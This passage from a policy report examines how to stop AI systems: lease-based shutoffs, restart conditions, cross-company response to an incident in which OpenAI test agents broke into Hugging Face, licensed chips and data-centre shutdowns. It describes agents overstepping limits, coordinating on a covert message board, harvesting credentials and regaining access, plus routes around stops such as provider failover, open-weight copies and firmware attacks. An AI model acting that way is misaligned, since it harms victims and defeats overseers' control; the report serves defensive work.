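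This is the worst case, in which all 50 agents renewed their leases just before the order. If they renew every 12 hours at evenly spread times and go offline when the order is given, their leases have an average of 18 hours left. That reduces their share to 900 agent-hours, which is still most of the total.

Stopping the 800 agents on the fast platforms instantly would cut the total by only 1%. Shortening the lease from 24 hours to four would cut it to about 363 agent-hours, a reduction of 73%. A provider with limited time and money should therefore work on its slowest deployments, unless those are also the least dangerous. Agent-hours measure activity rather than harm, and one agent with access to a bank account may do more harm than 50 that summarise maintenance reports.

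### Failing closed and failing open

A shorter lease also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If agents renew their leases halfway through, an agent on a 24-hour lease can survive any outage of the lease service shorter than 12 hours. On a four-hour lease, the first agents stop two hours into an outage, and a five-hour outage stops all of them.

This is the general trade-off between failing closed and failing open:

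| Situation | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider orders a stop but can't reach the deployment | Stops when the lease lapses | Keeps running |
| Somebody deliberately blocks the stop order | Stops when the lease lapses | Keeps running |
| The local internet connection fails | Stops without good reason if the fault outlasts the lease | Keeps running |
| The lease service itself breaks down | Every deployment eventually stops | Keeps running |

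Failing closed is better when an uncontrolled agent could do more damage than a stopped one. That is probably true of the purchasing agent's payments, because the pump maker can wait to buy bearings if the agent loses contact with the lease service for a few hours. It isn't true of the agent's invoice checks, which have to continue for the company to catch bad invoices.

A deployer can choose separately for each of the agent's powers. The pump maker could put the payments credential on a one-hour lease and permission to read the stock file on a 24-hour lease. It could also change the accounts system to hold invoices whenever the agent is silent. A long outage would then remove the agent's powers one by one, starting with the most dangerous, and leave the company in a safe state.

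When a model runs only on a provider's or cloud company's servers, a broken connection cuts off its output, so the model already fails closed in that respect. The agent program itself may keep running, however.

### When a withdrawn model may return

Rules for stopping AI systems rarely cover restarting them. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments and found none that fully specifies when a system may resume operation. The June case suggests some conditions for restarting.

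Someone must find the cause of the fault and show that the repair works. At a minimum, they should reproduce the fault on the old version and then fail to reproduce it on the new one. Preferably, someone other than the developer does this, as the Commerce Department's researchers did with Fable 5.

The test also has to reflect how an attacker would behave. A classifier that blocks a technique 99% of the time sounds close to perfect, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be:

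1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic also says that anything that gets through is too vague to help an attacker. It keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those from cloud customers, so it may notice someone who keeps trying. The calculation shows why a restart should depend on both the classifier and this kind of monitoring.

The parties also need to agree beforehand on how serious a fault has to be. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

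- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would have made the June dispute between Anthropic and the government more specific. But the companies drafting the scale develop or sell the models it would apply to, and Anthropic's published outline includes no score at which a company would have to withdraw a model or could bring one back.

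Restoring the model needs as much care as withdrawing it. Each platform should receive a signed order naming the repaired version, because a cloud company that only reversed its earlier change might bring back the old model without the new classifier. Restoring the model in stages limits the damage if the repair fails, provided somebody is watching the early users and can stop the next stage.

Deployers have to check their own systems too. If the pump maker's agent had lost its model on 12 June and regained it on 1 July, its task list would have been 19 days old. Staff might have bought the missing parts by telephone in the meantime. Before letting the agent continue, the company should compare the list with its current stock and orders, or the agent may buy those parts again.

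## Halting activity spread over several organisations

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, every company involved knew which model had to stop and who had made it. If an agent attacks another organisation's systems, there may be nobody who knows both of these things. The victim sees the harm, the developer can stop the model and a cloud company runs some of the servers, but each may not know how the others are involved.

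In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did some of it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

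### What Hugging Face could stop by itself

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run their own code there, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face also owned one of the agents' channels, a public dataset on its site that the captured servers checked every five seconds for the agents' instructions.

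Hugging Face could take all of these measures without knowing the source, because they concerned its own systems. But it could not stop the agents themselves, or tell whether they would return by another route. It advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Other companies' safety measures then slowed Hugging Face's investigation. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. Providers could also approve known security teams in advance, so that safeguards don't block their requests as attacks.

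It is hard to say how much damage the cut-off prevented. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. These included the runs of all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, but other agents were still downloading the company's source code early on 13 July.

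### How OpenAI traced the agents to itself

| Date in July (UTC) | Event | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 days |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | 6 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 8 days 7 hours |
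| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | The companies link their two investigations | 9 days |

On 17 July, three days before the two companies made the connection, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew what evidence the other held.

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

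OpenAI therefore found the link partly by luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, there would have been no alert on 19 July and perhaps no call about the credentials. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the FBI was alerted well before OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI made the first stops about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud account. Some of these belonged to its security monitoring tool. Under its present 30-minute rule, OpenAI would probably have paused the tests about two hours before the agents reached those secrets.

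### What OpenAI then shut down

OpenAI started with the ExploitGym runs and widened the stop over the next ten days:

- On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from starting at all, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut the test environment's outbound network access.
- By 23 July, it had reported all work on the research model's family as shut down and locked the models' trained parameters.
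- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version of the model, which had been receiving little traffic and which staff had missed.

OpenAI spent several days looking for every copy of one model family on its own premises and still missed one. The missed copy shows why the inventory described earlier has to include a company's private test versions.

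Stopping the research model alone on 13 July would not have prevented the events of 19 July, because some of the agents active that day ran on a different model. These agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A complete stop has to end the agents' runs and remove any keys and code they leave behind.

OpenAI did not need to withdraw its commercial products. The tests used a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked the public version's safeguards, and the company reports that the incident did not affect product availability. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to the tests only after it had identified them as the source.

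### The message board

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they all used. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that around 700 agents later took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that were active there as the attack began, over 90% took part.

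The board was a good place to intervene because one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, another agent posted a working method for extracting data, and hundreds then switched to the attack. If OpenAI had blocked the board on 9 July, each agent would have had to find the credentials and the method by itself. Hugging Face could not have blocked the board, since it was inside OpenAI's systems.

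Shutting down the leading agent would probably have achieved less. METR traced assignments back to this agent in 9 of 30 sampled runs, but its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became more active, so by then the group depended much less on it.

Agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. A responder who found the board could have posted a STOP, but, like the stopping texts on websites, it would have worked only if the agents cooperated.

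OpenAI had already closed one such board. On 27 June, responders to the first alert saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Citing a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company also deleted the messages. A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages in it.

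Closing a channel therefore gives responders time, but agents that keep running may open another. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests paused until it understood why the board existed. Information can get lost between two teams in one company as easily as between two companies. The responders on 27 June had found the board, but according to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages.

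A narrower pause might have been enough. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Suspending them would have left 78% of the test running and removed much of the reason to look for help. However, OpenAI worked this out only afterwards.

Staff should copy a channel before closing it. METR's investigation relied on a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories (separate storage areas) that agents had used for messages.

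### Cases that took longer

The nine days from break-in to attribution were fairly short compared with the delays in two other cases. In one, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

That delay has two parts. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did so, and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first part but not the second, which depends on a company knowing whom to tell and being willing to report it.

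Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest intrusions may therefore have gone unexplained for three months or more. Lu writes that recent incidents during testing have revealed weaknesses including inadequate monitoring and failure to stop or escalate, and cites both companies' cases.

In such cases, a stop ordered after attribution may come long after the harm. Its main use is then to prevent a repeat and help find other victims.

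### Matching the incident to a stop

The four questions that Feldgoise and colleagues would have anyone answer before issuing a stop order had very different answers a week apart:

| Question | Hugging Face on 13 July | Both companies on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the incident originate? | An unknown group of agents using many short-lived machines | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs |
| What is the least disruptive measure that would end it? | Closing the flaws and cancelling the stolen credentials | Stopping the runs and the message board, then the models if needed |
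| Who owns that measure? | Hugging Face, for its own systems only | OpenAI, with Organization 1 able to close the storage account |
| How can they verify that it worked? | By watching for new access to its servers | By also looking for new runs, new messages and remaining copies of the model |

Hugging Face could answer the last three questions well enough to protect itself without answering the first. An order to OpenAI would have been more effective, but on 13 July nobody had a reason to send one. A government official with legal power over every AI company in the country would have had no reason to send one either.

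Other organisations also held some of the evidence. Organization 1 hosted the account in which agents stored stolen credentials. Modal, a cloud company, hosted a customer's program that the agents took over and used as a base for the attack. Closing the account or the program might have interrupted the agents, although they could have moved elsewhere. Modal's own platform remained secure, so the company may have seen little more than heavy use by one customer.

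### Identifying an agent

People harmed by an AI agent would get help sooner if they could tell who was responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that others can look up, partly because it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes identifiers in a wider set of shared systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

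Suppose a pump maker's AI quotation agent sends one supplier 400 emails in a night. If each email carries an identifier, the supplier can look it up and find the pump maker's emergency number. The emergency contact should be someone who can stop that particular agent. In this case it should be the pump maker, because the model's provider could stop the agent only by cutting off the company's whole account.

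Identifiers would probably have helped Hugging Face less. The agents used real people's credentials, so much of their activity would have appeared to come from those users. They also reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, which might have bypassed any system that labelled their traffic. The server name in Hugging Face's records was an accidental identifier, but it did not lead to OpenAI until the two companies compared what they knew.

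### Making contact quickly

Even a victim that knows which organisation is responsible has to reach it quickly. If the 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over two days, the agents took about 350 an hour. If the victim had to wait eight hours for someone to start work, the agents would have taken another 2,800 actions in that time. An emergency contact therefore has to be a person who is on duty at night and at weekends and has the authority to pause a run.

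As with a provider's stop order, whoever receives the request needs to know it is genuine. E-mails and chat messages are poor proof, particularly during a break-in. The agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to send messages posing as employees. Companies could agree on telephone numbers beforehand, or sign requests with keys kept outside their normal network.

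A caller may have useful evidence even if nobody can verify their identity. If a stranger reports an attack and supplies a log containing an internal server's name, the developer can check its own records within minutes and pause the suspected run while it does so.

Organisations also need to agree on what to send. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the facts METR wants investigators to establish, such as which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so an emergency report has to be much shorter. It could give the times of the activity, the network addresses, the accounts and credentials involved, the action requested and a callback number.

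Credentials are especially useful because two organisations can compare them without revealing them. Each computes a fingerprint, a short code that is always the same for the same credential. If the credential is long and random, nobody can practically recover it from the fingerprint.

Hugging Face could have published the fingerprints of its stolen credentials with its announcement on 16 July. OpenAI could then have searched its test environment for matches when it made contact the next day. Some of those credentials had been on the agents' message board since 11 July, so a search that included the board would probably have connected the incidents three days sooner. The search might also have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

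### Who should act first

The organisations also have to decide who acts first. Waiting for agreement during an attack would be worse than a slightly untidy stop, so a sensible default would be:

1. The victim immediately blocks the activity on its own systems and keeps its logs.
2. The developer pauses the suspected runs as soon as it has credible evidence, before it has worked out the cause.
3. Cloud and storage companies copy the relevant accounts, then freeze them.
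4. The developer and the victim compare their records and search for other victims.

The copying in step 3 is easy to skip in an emergency. OpenAI preserved the files in the Organization 1 account, which included the Hugging Face credentials, while arranging to remove them from public view. If staff had deleted everything, they might have destroyed the evidence that connected the two incidents.

If a victim blocks an agent before the developer knows about it, the agent may turn to another target. Hugging Face had to block first because it didn't know whom to call. A victim that knows whom to call can block the agent and telephone the developer at the same time.

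### Privacy, forgery and secrecy

An identifier that stayed the same everywhere would let websites track the person or company behind an agent. For example, suppliers could combine their records of the pump maker's purchases. To prevent this, the agent could use a different random identifier with each organisation, and only the deployer or provider would be able to link them. A supplier that wants an agent to stop doesn't need to know whose agent it is, provided the message reaches someone who can stop it. But the deployer or provider could still leak the links between identifiers or have to give them to a court.

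People who want to cause harm can also steal an identifier or leave it out. Digital signatures make an identifier hard to forge, although they don't help if someone steals the signing key. Websites could restrict unidentified agents, for example by letting them browse a catalogue but not place orders, which would give honest deployers a reason to identify theirs. An agent that imitates a human visitor could still avoid these restrictions. Identifiers are therefore most useful when agents cause harm by accident and the organisation running them would stop them if it knew. The Hugging Face incident was such an accident, even though the agents' behaviour closely resembled a deliberate attack.

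Companies may resist sharing records that could reveal how their systems work. OpenAI withheld some figures from METR's report as intellectual property and allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. This concern matters little in an emergency, when the other organisation needs times, addresses and fingerprints but not a model's design or full reasoning. Embarrassment is a harder problem, because a developer that reports its own agents risks lawsuits and bad press, and a voluntary arrangement can't fully remove that reason to stay silent.

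### Contact across borders

Halting the activity is harder when the victim and the developer are in different countries. The developer may have no duty to answer a foreign company, and a demand to shut down a leading model might look like sabotage. Before 20 July, Hugging Face could not have told a government which country to contact.

National authorities could circulate fingerprints and network addresses without accusing anyone. Each country's contact point would pass them to domestic AI developers, which would search their records and pause any run that matched. A government would learn only that a match existed and whom to contact, so it would have to disclose less than in a joint investigation. This would still depend on developers reporting matches honestly.

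Much of the available material concerns work within one organisation. Lu points to joint guidance from three US agencies on handling incidents during training and testing, and to Australian guidance on securing test environments. These documents can help a company prepare, but they don't give it a contact in another country.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. To help stop an agent, it would need staff on duty at all hours on both sides, a way to authenticate messages, and a direct line from each government to its own developers. Both governments would also have to accept reports of incidents whose source is still unknown. A channel reserved for confirmed incidents would not have helped Hugging Face in the nine days before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

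## Switches in chips, data centres and the power supply

A provider can stop its model only on platforms that it runs or that cooperate with it. If thieves copy a model's trained parameters to their own servers, or the pump maker's program switches to an open-weight copy in the basement, the provider can't switch off that copy. But both copies still need processors, a building and electricity. A shutdown at any of these points works whichever model is running and doesn't need the developer's help.

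Stopping an AI system through its hardware is imprecise. One processor may serve a runaway agent and a hospital within the same second, so halting it cuts off both. Halting the processor may also leave part of the agent running. Large models usually run on accelerators, processors specialised for AI, while the agent program runs on an ordinary processor and could still send any queued payments.

### A chip that needs a licence to run

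Most designs for stopping a chip are versions of the lease described earlier. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers a lease necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) was up to date. Where the rules required a licence, the chip would also need a current one from its manufacturer or a regulator.

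Petrie would instead spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance of operations is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
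5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

Each block performs a small but essential task, such as part of an addition or routing data across the chip. When the blocks halt, the chip can no longer compute correctly. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

The allowance counts work rather than time, so the owner can't extend it by setting a clock back. But the authoriser can't know exactly when an unlicensed chip will stop. If a licence covers 24 hours of work at full load, a fully loaded chip stops within a day of a refusal, while a chip at a quarter of that load can continue for four days.

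A licensed chip's allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so cutting the power erases any permission it had left. This is useful in an emergency because the chip stays off even if somebody restores the power. However, every chip in a data centre would also need a new licence after an ordinary power failure.

A refusal doesn't have to stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, so an hour's work would take more than four days. That would make most AI services useless but might leave enough capacity to save data.

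Petrie uses so many blocks because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit once a block also includes defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

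*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks its use against a set of rules. A secure enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator if someone tried to break in. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but Ansari notes that it creates a single point of failure.

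Rules of this kind could eventually make hardware stops more precise. Petrie suggests licences that allow only a particular model or approved type of work. An authoriser could then refuse to license a stolen model while the hospital's software kept running on the same chips. Petrie proposes this for later development, and the basic off-switch has not yet been built.

### What already exists

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The rating "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

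| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's access to its chips | Currently deployable | Cloud companies already do this |
| A chip proves which software it is running | Near-term with commercial technology; requires R&D against a state with physical access | The H100 has some of the necessary features |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D | Petrie has published a circuit-level design |
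| Remote disablement of chips after sale | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Proposals |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype |

Some of the components are common in other products. CNAS points out that security hardware on iPhones prevents people from installing unauthorised applications, and that some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. According to Fist (2024), the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated in November 2023 how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Their prototype controlled one model, which is much easier than controlling everything an accelerator does.

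The fastest route would be a firmware update to existing chips. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimates that chips with three fairly common security features could support licences within a year. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. However, Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker could replace the firmware, then disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the manufacturer's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed. A firmware licence would therefore work much better on a law-abiding company than on a skilled thief.

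New hardware would take longer. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034, too late for licensed chips to help in an emergency in the next year or two.

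### Who should hold the keys

Anyone who controls the signing key controls every chip that depends on it. Petrie considers two disasters. A thief could copy the key and issue unlimited licences, or an attacker could destroy every copy and permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places protects against losing the key but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage in both cases.

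With a single holder, decisions are quick, but one theft, bribe or unanswered telephone can defeat the system. The alternative is to have n holders and require k of them to agree. Take an invented system with five holders who can order a stop. When a stop is necessary, each has a 90% chance of being reachable and agreeing. When somebody attempts a wrongful stop, each has a 5% chance of approving it, through theft, pressure or error. If the holders act independently, the risks are:

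| Approvals needed | A wrongful stop succeeds | A necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With a three-of-five rule, for example, a necessary stop fails if only two, one or none of the holders approve it:

(10 × 0.9² × 0.1³) + (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

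Requiring four of the five holders instead of three makes a wrongful stop about 40 times less likely, but a necessary stop then fails about one time in 12. The three-of-five rule makes both errors less likely than relying on a single holder does. This advantage shrinks if the holders share a weakness. With a 2% chance that one network fault cuts off all five, a necessary stop under the three-of-five rule fails almost 3% of the time.

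This calculation is for an order that turns something off. It is reversed for licensed chips, which need signatures to keep running. If k of five holders must sign each renewal, 6 − k refusals are enough to stop the chips. Under a five-of-five rule, any one holder can stop them all, and if each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, 41% of renewals fail even when nobody wants to stop the chips. Under a two-of-five rule, four holders must refuse before the chips stop, and a thief needs only two keys to keep them running.

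Ansari cites an international proposal in which licences would need approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Requiring approval from all of them would give every government its own kill switch. Ansari also lists unsolved practical problems, such as what happens when one party doesn't respond.

People could not approve each licence individually. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Software would have to sign them, and the key holders would decide when it should refuse. They would need to protect the software's instructions as carefully as the keys.

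A reasonable arrangement would let any two of five holders suspend renewals for a few hours, but require three to extend the suspension. That allows a quick response while limiting how long two dishonest or mistaken holders can keep the chips off. The holders should work for different institutions, because if all five reported to the same minister, that minister would effectively control the decision.

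### Objections to licensed chips

New security blocks can't be added to the millions of chips already in use. Defenders of licensing reply that firmware or added hardware could cover some of these chips, and that old chips eventually become uncompetitive for training the most advanced models. This obsolescence is less reassuring for a kill switch, because a chip too old to train a leading model may still run a harmful agent well.

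A determined owner could also tamper with licensed chips. Ansari argues that protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence when a state does it. Even a state could not easily edit thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture is a bigger danger, because it would appear in every chip of that type. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found no single technique that gives enough protection against such attacks, and recommended combining several.

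The licensing system can fail even if nobody attacks it. In case the connection breaks, Petrie suggests satellite links, licences that last for days, or even carrying the data on a storage device. But as with other leases, a longer licence delays a necessary stop. Petrie also acknowledges that a faulty security block could halt a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

The political objection may be harder to overcome. A foreign buyer would need permission from the seller's government to use its own computers. CNAS replies that controls on the chip could replace broader export bans, so US companies might be able to sell to customers they must now refuse. It also argues that the system needs no secret monitoring or hidden access. But a buyer may object to the switch even if its design is completely public, and the June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models would not have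 reassured such a buyer.

Nvidia took the buyers' side in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Nvidia argued that built-in kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in US technology, but it accepted optional software features under the owner's control. Its position matters because outsiders can't easily build this system without the chip makers. Petrie and Aarne note that firmware updates generally need the manufacturer's signature and changes to the chip itself need its substantial help.

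US lawmakers could require that help. Perez found in October 2026 that Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but not an off-switch.

An authoriser could still refuse to renew a chip's licence if the chip failed a location check. In this check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari rates the software version of the check as near-term.

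### Disconnecting a data centre

People can already disconnect a data centre without any change to its chips. The table gives a rough guide to the main options.

| Action | Who can do it | How quickly | What keeps running | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down one customer's servers | The cloud operator | Usually minutes | The customer's servers elsewhere | Very little |
| Disconnect a building from the network | The data-centre operator or its network suppliers | Minutes to hours | The servers themselves, with no outside contact | Every online service in the building |
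| Switch off all power inside the building | The data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes once staff act | Servers in other buildings | Everything in the building |
| Cut the supply from the grid | The electricity company | Minutes to hours | The data centre, on backup power | Possibly other customers on the same line |

Disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid may fail to shut it down because of backup power. Data centres typically have batteries that keep the servers running while diesel generators start. If a site has fuel for 48 hours and the electricity company disconnects it on Friday at noon, the servers may run until Sunday at noon, or longer if a fuel lorry arrives. An order to cut the power therefore also has to reach whoever can shut off the batteries and generators. If the data centre's operator refuses, officials may have to enter the building.

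Cutting the network is often the better first step. It prevents the agents from reaching outside systems but preserves the servers' memory for investigators. The agents can keep computing and may resume their work if reconnected, so staff should end their programs before restoring the connection. A network cut also interrupts anyone who controls equipment through the building's network, and their work may be more urgent than the agents' work.

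Suppose a harmful agent uses 200 of the 10,000 servers in a building. An operator who can identify those 200 should shut them down. If nobody can identify them, disconnecting the whole building stops the agent there but also interrupts 9,800 unrelated servers. If half the agent's activity is in another country, that half continues despite the disruption.

Most places have no clear law on who could order such a stop. Perez proposes emergency authority over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and a duty to maintain a working means of shutdown at each site.

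### Last-resort global options

Cutting power works only if people know which buildings to target. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much more extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The paper, published by RAND, assesses three responses that the United States might conceivably attempt alone and at short notice:

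- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics through electromagnetic pulses. The effect on computers inside buildings is highly uncertain, and a global effect might need more than a hundred explosions. They would probably do enormous damage to power and communications, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack.
- A shutdown of the global internet would need control over many organisations in different countries. It would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and would probably still leave some connections working.
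- Specialised AI programs could hunt down the rogue system. This would be more targeted, but it remains speculative and people might lose control of the hunters too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread globally. This casts doubt on Nguyen's claim to USA Today that shutting down the internet would be guaranteed to stop an AI system. Where people can identify specific targets, Vermeer considers it better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

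## Whether halted activity moves to deployments the stop does not cover

Cutting the power to one region stops the AI systems there, but their work may resume in a region that still has power. Smaller stops have the same weakness. If the pump maker's provider suspends its account after the bearings orders, the purchasing agent loses its model. The buying may still continue if something else can run the agent.

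### Five routes around a stop

| Route | Who causes the move | What it needs | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program restarts on another server | Hosting software or the deployer's staff | A copy of the program and credentials that still work | Seconds to minutes |
| The program switches to another provider's model | The deployer, who set up the switch beforehand | An account with a second provider | Seconds |
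| Users change provider | Each user | Another provider willing to serve them | Minutes for one person, months for a large company |
| Somebody runs an open-weight copy | Anyone with the hardware | The published parameters, suitable processors and some skill | Hours if the hardware is ready, otherwise days or weeks |
| The agent continues itself elsewhere | The agent | Computing, credentials and a model that will answer it | Unknown outside tests |

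Restarting a program on another server gets around a stop only if the stop was applied at the old server. If the provider has suspended the account, it will refuse the new copy's requests too. Hosting companies sell automatic restart as protection against failed machines, so this workaround certainly works. Revoking the agent's credentials largely blocks it.

Automatic switching between providers can get around a stop applied at the model. Many companies route their agents' requests through a gateway, which sends each request to a preferred provider and tries another if it fails. A suspended account and an overloaded server both produce a failed request, so a simple gateway tries another provider in either case. The pump maker's agent could be ordering bearings again within seconds, through a provider that has no record of the earlier orders, without anyone at the company deciding to allow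 it. There seem to be no public figures on how often halted work resumes this way.

Users can also move by choice. Tiezhen Wang, a former regional head at Hugging Face, said moving a large company's AI systems typically takes several months (*Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, Reuters report in Geo News, 2026). The same report describes start-ups and smaller firms as much faster.

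Malicious users may already be using other deployments when one is stopped. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described operators who used several companies' models side by side, so a ban by one company would have left them with the others. This doesn't show how much of their work continued after a ban.

People can also use an open-weight model to get round a refusal for a good purpose, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log of the July attack. No provider could have prevented this, and Ansari accepts that controls which work through providers are less effective on models that people run themselves. He adds that compression increasingly lets capable models run on consumer hardware, so copies could run in more and more places.

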